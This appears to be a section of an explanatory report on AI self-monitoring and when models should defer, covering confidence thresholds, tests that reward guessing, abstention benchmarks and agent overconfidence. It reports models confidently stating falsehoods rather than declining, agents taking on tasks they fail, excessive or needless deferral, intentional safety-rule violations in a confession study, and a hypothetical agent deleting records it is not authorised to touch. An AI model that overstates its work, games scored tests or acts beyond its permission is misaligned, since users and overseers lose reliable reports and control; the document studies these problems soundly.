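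Similar problems arise when developers train models to disclose their own misconduct. Yona and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joglekar and colleagues, in which models learned to confess to intentional violations of safety rules, but the ability did not transfer to factual errors. They explain that a model can't be trained to report an error it doesn't represent internally. That is plausible, because a model that confidently gives the wrong date may have no sign of its error, unlike a model that has information about a rule it deliberately broke. Developers therefore need to improve models' ability to detect their own factual errors before they can expect models to report them more reliably.

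When a model misbehaves, the transcript often contains the evidence, and another model could find it there. A confession adds most when the transcript doesn't show what the model did or was trying to do, and it then depends on the model having privileged access to that information. But a grader also has the least to check the confession against in those cases, so it is hard to reward the model for telling the truth.

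## Which criteria matter for knowing when to defer?

A reader who sees "70% sure" next to a date can decide whether to look it up. When a model sorts insurance claims or edits a company's code, there may be nobody to make that decision. The model then has to choose which cases to handle and which to *defer*, meaning pass to a person, a tool or another system. A well-calibrated confidence rating doesn't help if the model handles every case regardless of the rating.

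### When is an answer worth the risk?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and deferring earns nothing. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)c

This is more than zero when

p > c / (1 + c)

If one mistake cancels out four right answers, c is 4 and the model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Wang and colleagues used the same rule in their experiment with penalties.

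We can apply it to the two models that each got seven of ten questions right. Model A gives 70% confidence every time. Model B gives 95% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong.

| Cost of a mistake | Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 50% | Answers all ten, scores 4 | Answers all ten, scores 4 |
| 4 points | 80% | Defers all ten, scores 0 | Answers all ten, scores −5 |
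| 9 points | 90% | Defers all ten, scores 0 | Answers the seven it gets right, scores 7 |

When the penalty for a mistake is 4 points, Model A scores higher, but only because it always defers. Model B loses points because it acts on its stated confidence of 85% without adjusting for its record. If someone who knew that record set its threshold at 90%, it would score 7 instead of −5. The rule happens to set the threshold at 90% in the last row.

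If people set the threshold from a model's past results, the model's confidence only needs to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that decides alone when to defer also needs to be calibrated, at least near the threshold. If Model B gave 40% confidence when the true figure was zero, the error would do no harm, since the model would defer either way.

Deferring rarely earns exactly zero, because the result depends on who takes over. Suppose that person is right with probability q and her time costs k points. The model should then answer when

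p > q − k / (1 + c)

Suppose a model can hand cases over to a doctor who is right 90% of the time. If consulting her is free, as delegating is in Ackerman's Delegate Game, the model should defer whenever it is less than 90% sure of its own answer. If consulting her costs 1 point and a mistake costs 4, the threshold drops to 65%. The model can't learn the doctor's accuracy or the cost of consulting her by monitoring itself, so even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't tell it when to defer.

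### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests that developers use to compare models don't penalize mistakes, so the threshold for answering is zero and any guess is better than none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a major reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence.

In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that invented answers begin in pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to invent an answer for at least 20% of birthdays after pretraining. The paper argues that these errors are not inevitable, because post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead.

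On a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" is never the best response, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models that are identical except that one always admits when it is unsure and the other guesses. The one that guesses gets the higher score, so developers who train and select models for high scores will favour it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but perhaps less than it would give a fair answer containing a falsehood.

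They propose changing the established tests instead of adding new ones about honesty. Each question would state a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. This reverses the deferral rule by calculating the penalty from the threshold, so a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9 points. If the threshold isn't stated, no single model can be best at every penalty, because some penalties favor a bold model and others a cautious one. If the instructions state it, one model can adapt to all of them.

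The argument proves that guessing raises scores on such tests, but it doesn't show how much of models' guessing the tests cause. Human raters who mark down expressions of doubt could have a similar effect. The remedy also relies on models following a stated threshold, and the leading models in the experiment Moon cites only partly did so.

### Abstention tests in 2026

Some tests now measure how models handle questions they can't answer correctly. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis, reports a *hallucination rate*. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly in spring 2026 and had a hallucination rate of 86%. So out of every 100 questions, it got about 37 wrong and declined about 6. The rate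 was 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that by November, Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2% on a revised version of the test, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the rate is still defined the same way, the model gave at most two or three wrong answers per 100 questions. The two versions of the test aren't strictly comparable, but this is strong evidence that a leading model can decline most of the factual questions it would otherwise get wrong.

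The rate doesn't count the right answers that a model withholds, so a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't penalise wrong answers, and it ranks models differently. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy on the revised test and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

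Other tests use questions that nobody could answer as they stand, for example because a necessary number is missing. The best known, AbstentionBench, draws on 20 datasets in subjects from school mathematics to medical interviews. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) explains that it mixes in answerable questions, so that a model can't do well by declining everything. Models did poorly on several tests of this kind in the first half of 2026:

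- According to *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), leading models declined only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information, although they did well on the solvable ones.
- *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) describes a test with 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction for a robot. Six leading models declined 41.3% of the instructions that mentioned a missing object. When an instruction could refer to more than one object, they declined 2.6%.

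More reasoning often makes models worse at abstaining when they should. GPT-5.4 declined fewer of the robot instructions when it reasoned for longer. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), AbstentionBench also found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Rewarding shorter reasoning may help, according to *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026).

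Some models recognise that information is missing and then answer anyway. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this looks like monitoring without control. But missing information is a fact about the question, and another model could notice it just as easily, so tests with such questions partly measure careful reading. They may also penalise good self-monitoring. AbstentionBench sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable, so a model that declines an answerable question because it can't solve it will look too cautious.

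### Agents that take on too much

An agent that works for hours has to decide whether to begin a task and, at every stage, whether to continue. Small chances of error add up over a long task. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each of 100 independent steps right has only a 37% chance of getting them all right.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. All the models were overconfident, though most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they could solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

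Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and succeeded, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and could decline at no cost. It could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the contracts it would complete successfully would average 50 cents per contract offered.

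By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate barely changed, and its profit was about zero. But Sonnet's estimates had become no better at separating the tasks it could do from those it couldn't.

The model could still earn more with the same estimates by being choosier about which contracts it accepts. Suppose a model can fulfil five of ten contracts, and earns $1 for each one it fulfils and loses $1 for each one it accepts but can't fulfil. It gives a 90% chance of success to four of the five it can fulfil and to one it can't, and 70% to the rest. If it accepts all ten, it breaks even. If it accepts only the contracts at 90%, it fulfils four, fails one and makes $3. Model B needed the same correction, but Sonnet made it on its own after seeing some failures.

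Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates. Control therefore worked fairly well in this experiment, and overconfidence caused most of the poor results. Wang's models, by contrast, kept answering however large the penalty. One possible reason for the difference is that Barkan's models had to give an estimate with every decision and could see how much money they had lost.

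In a third experiment, models tried to repair software in up to 70 steps and estimated their chance of success after each one. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, though Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know the task. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve and slowly on those they would fail, so their estimates were most informative early on. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

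*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) describes the opposite pattern, in which agents became less confident as they worked. Their confidence fell about as much when they went on to succeed as when they went on to fail, so a drop in confidence was not a reason to ask for help.

Poor estimates are a particular problem when a cheap model does the routine work and passes the hard cases to a stronger one. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points. The small model Qwen3.5-9B, which had more need to defer, overestimated its own by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the overestimates grew to 15 and 41 points.

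### Models that underrate themselves

The newest models may instead underestimate their general abilities, as recent models did in some quick experiments that Variengien published in December 2026 in *LLMs don't know who they are*. Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model, and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 estimated similar scores for themselves on the Epoch Capability Index, which combines results from many tests. Letting the models search the web and run code to test themselves barely changed their estimates. The changes happened mostly because a model found out how recent its training data was and concluded that it must be a newer model.

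Variengien suspects that models judge themselves by what their training text says about older models, and retain little from the hard tasks they solved during training. In Flavell's terms, their metacognitive knowledge would be out of date. This doesn't contradict Barkan's results, because a model can underrate its general ability and still be overconfident about a particular task. Developers can correct outdated self-knowledge fairly easily by putting a model's name and track record in its instructions.

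Underconfidence also causes problems. A doctor who has to review every case gains nothing from the model, and people who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading them. But how much deferral is too much depends on how serious a mistake would be. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) tested models on dated facts about the American economy, such as share prices and interest rate decisions, and asked them whether they knew each value or were guessing. GPT-5 got 76% of the facts right but claimed to know only 38%. It got 61% right among those it said it didn't know.

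Those figures imply that GPT-5 was right about nearly all the facts it claimed to know. Suppose it had deferred on the rest:

| Cost of a mistake | Score per 100 facts if it answers everything | Score if it answers only what it claims to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 52 | 38 |
| 4 points | −20 | 38 |

GPT-5 would be too cautious in the first row and sensible in the second. Its caution becomes sensible when the penalty for a mistake is about 1.6 points, because the threshold is then 61%.

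### When deployed agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how often Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stopped to ask its users a question. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to figures from the study quoted by the software company Cosmic.

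Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask questions unnecessarily or at the wrong moment. Complexity is also a surface cue, so an agent that asked more questions whenever a request was long would produce the same pattern without monitoring its own uncertainty.

A better test could be modeled on the trials on which Hampton's monkeys had no choice. In tasks where mistakes do no harm, developers could randomly pick some of the moments when an agent is about to ask a question and make it continue without an answer. If it makes no more mistakes at those moments than at others, when it asks has little to do with how likely it is to fail.

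Many of the stops had other causes. By its own classification, Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13% of cases, to ask for missing passwords or access in 12%, and to get approval for an action in 11%. An agent could stop for any of these reasons while being certain that it could do the work.

### What a rule or an outside monitor can replace

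Control is essential for deferral because uncertainty has to affect what happens next, whereas an honest report requires only that it affect what the model says. A harness outside the model can supply that control by sending a case to a person when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. The combined system then defers well even if the model on its own would have answered everything.

In familiar conditions, developers can also do without the model's self-monitoring. Suppose a model gets 90% of geography questions right and 50% of law questions, and each correct answer earns 1 point while each mistake loses 4. Over 100 questions in each subject, the model gains 50 points on geography and loses 150 on law. A rule that sends every law question to a lawyer avoids that loss without using the model's confidence. With more data, a developer can replace the rule with a classifier trained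 to predict the model's mistakes.

Rules and classifiers rely on past cases, though. If users begin asking about a new tax, the model's past accuracy may be a poor guide to how often it will be right. The model's own signals may be more useful here, but on new subjects, the trained confidence that Yax and colleagues studied gave no warning of mistakes that a model made every time.

Privileged access and generality therefore matter more the further a model's work departs from the cases its developers have tested. Self-monitoring is least proven in those untested cases, so people shouldn't rely on it alone when a mistake would do serious harm. They can instead limit the damage from mistakes, for example by letting an agent work on a copy of the data until somebody has checked the result.

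Second-order representation matters less for deciding whether to defer than for deciding where to send the case. A state that represented what was wrong with the model's processing would help the model choose between asking the user, looking something up and calling a stronger model, though the wording of the request is often enough to make that choice.

### Competent but not authorised

Suppose an agent finds thousands of duplicate records in a company's customer database. It is certain, correctly, that they are duplicates and that it can delete them safely. It still should not delete them if they belong to another department or the law requires the company to keep them.

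The deferral rule can't account for this. However large the penalty c for a mistake, the confidence threshold c/(1 + c) stays below 100%, so a model that is certain will always go ahead. Its confidence measures how likely it is to do the task correctly, which isn't in doubt here.

Limits on a system's role work the same way. The clinical system that Liu and colleagues describe should also refer questions outside its scope to a doctor. *EARS* (2026) deals with agents that each do one job within a larger system and must decline requests that the system doesn't support, even though they might be able to answer them.

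An agent that is unsure whether it has permission should ask. But this is first-order uncertainty about what the user said or what the company allows, and the agent can't resolve it by examining its own processing. A permission system can also block a deletion without any input from the agent. By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval for every action, though Anthropic found that experienced users turn this off in more than 40% of sessions.

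Developers need to check authority separately from confidence. As models improve, the risk of error should require them to defer less often, but they will need permission as often as before.
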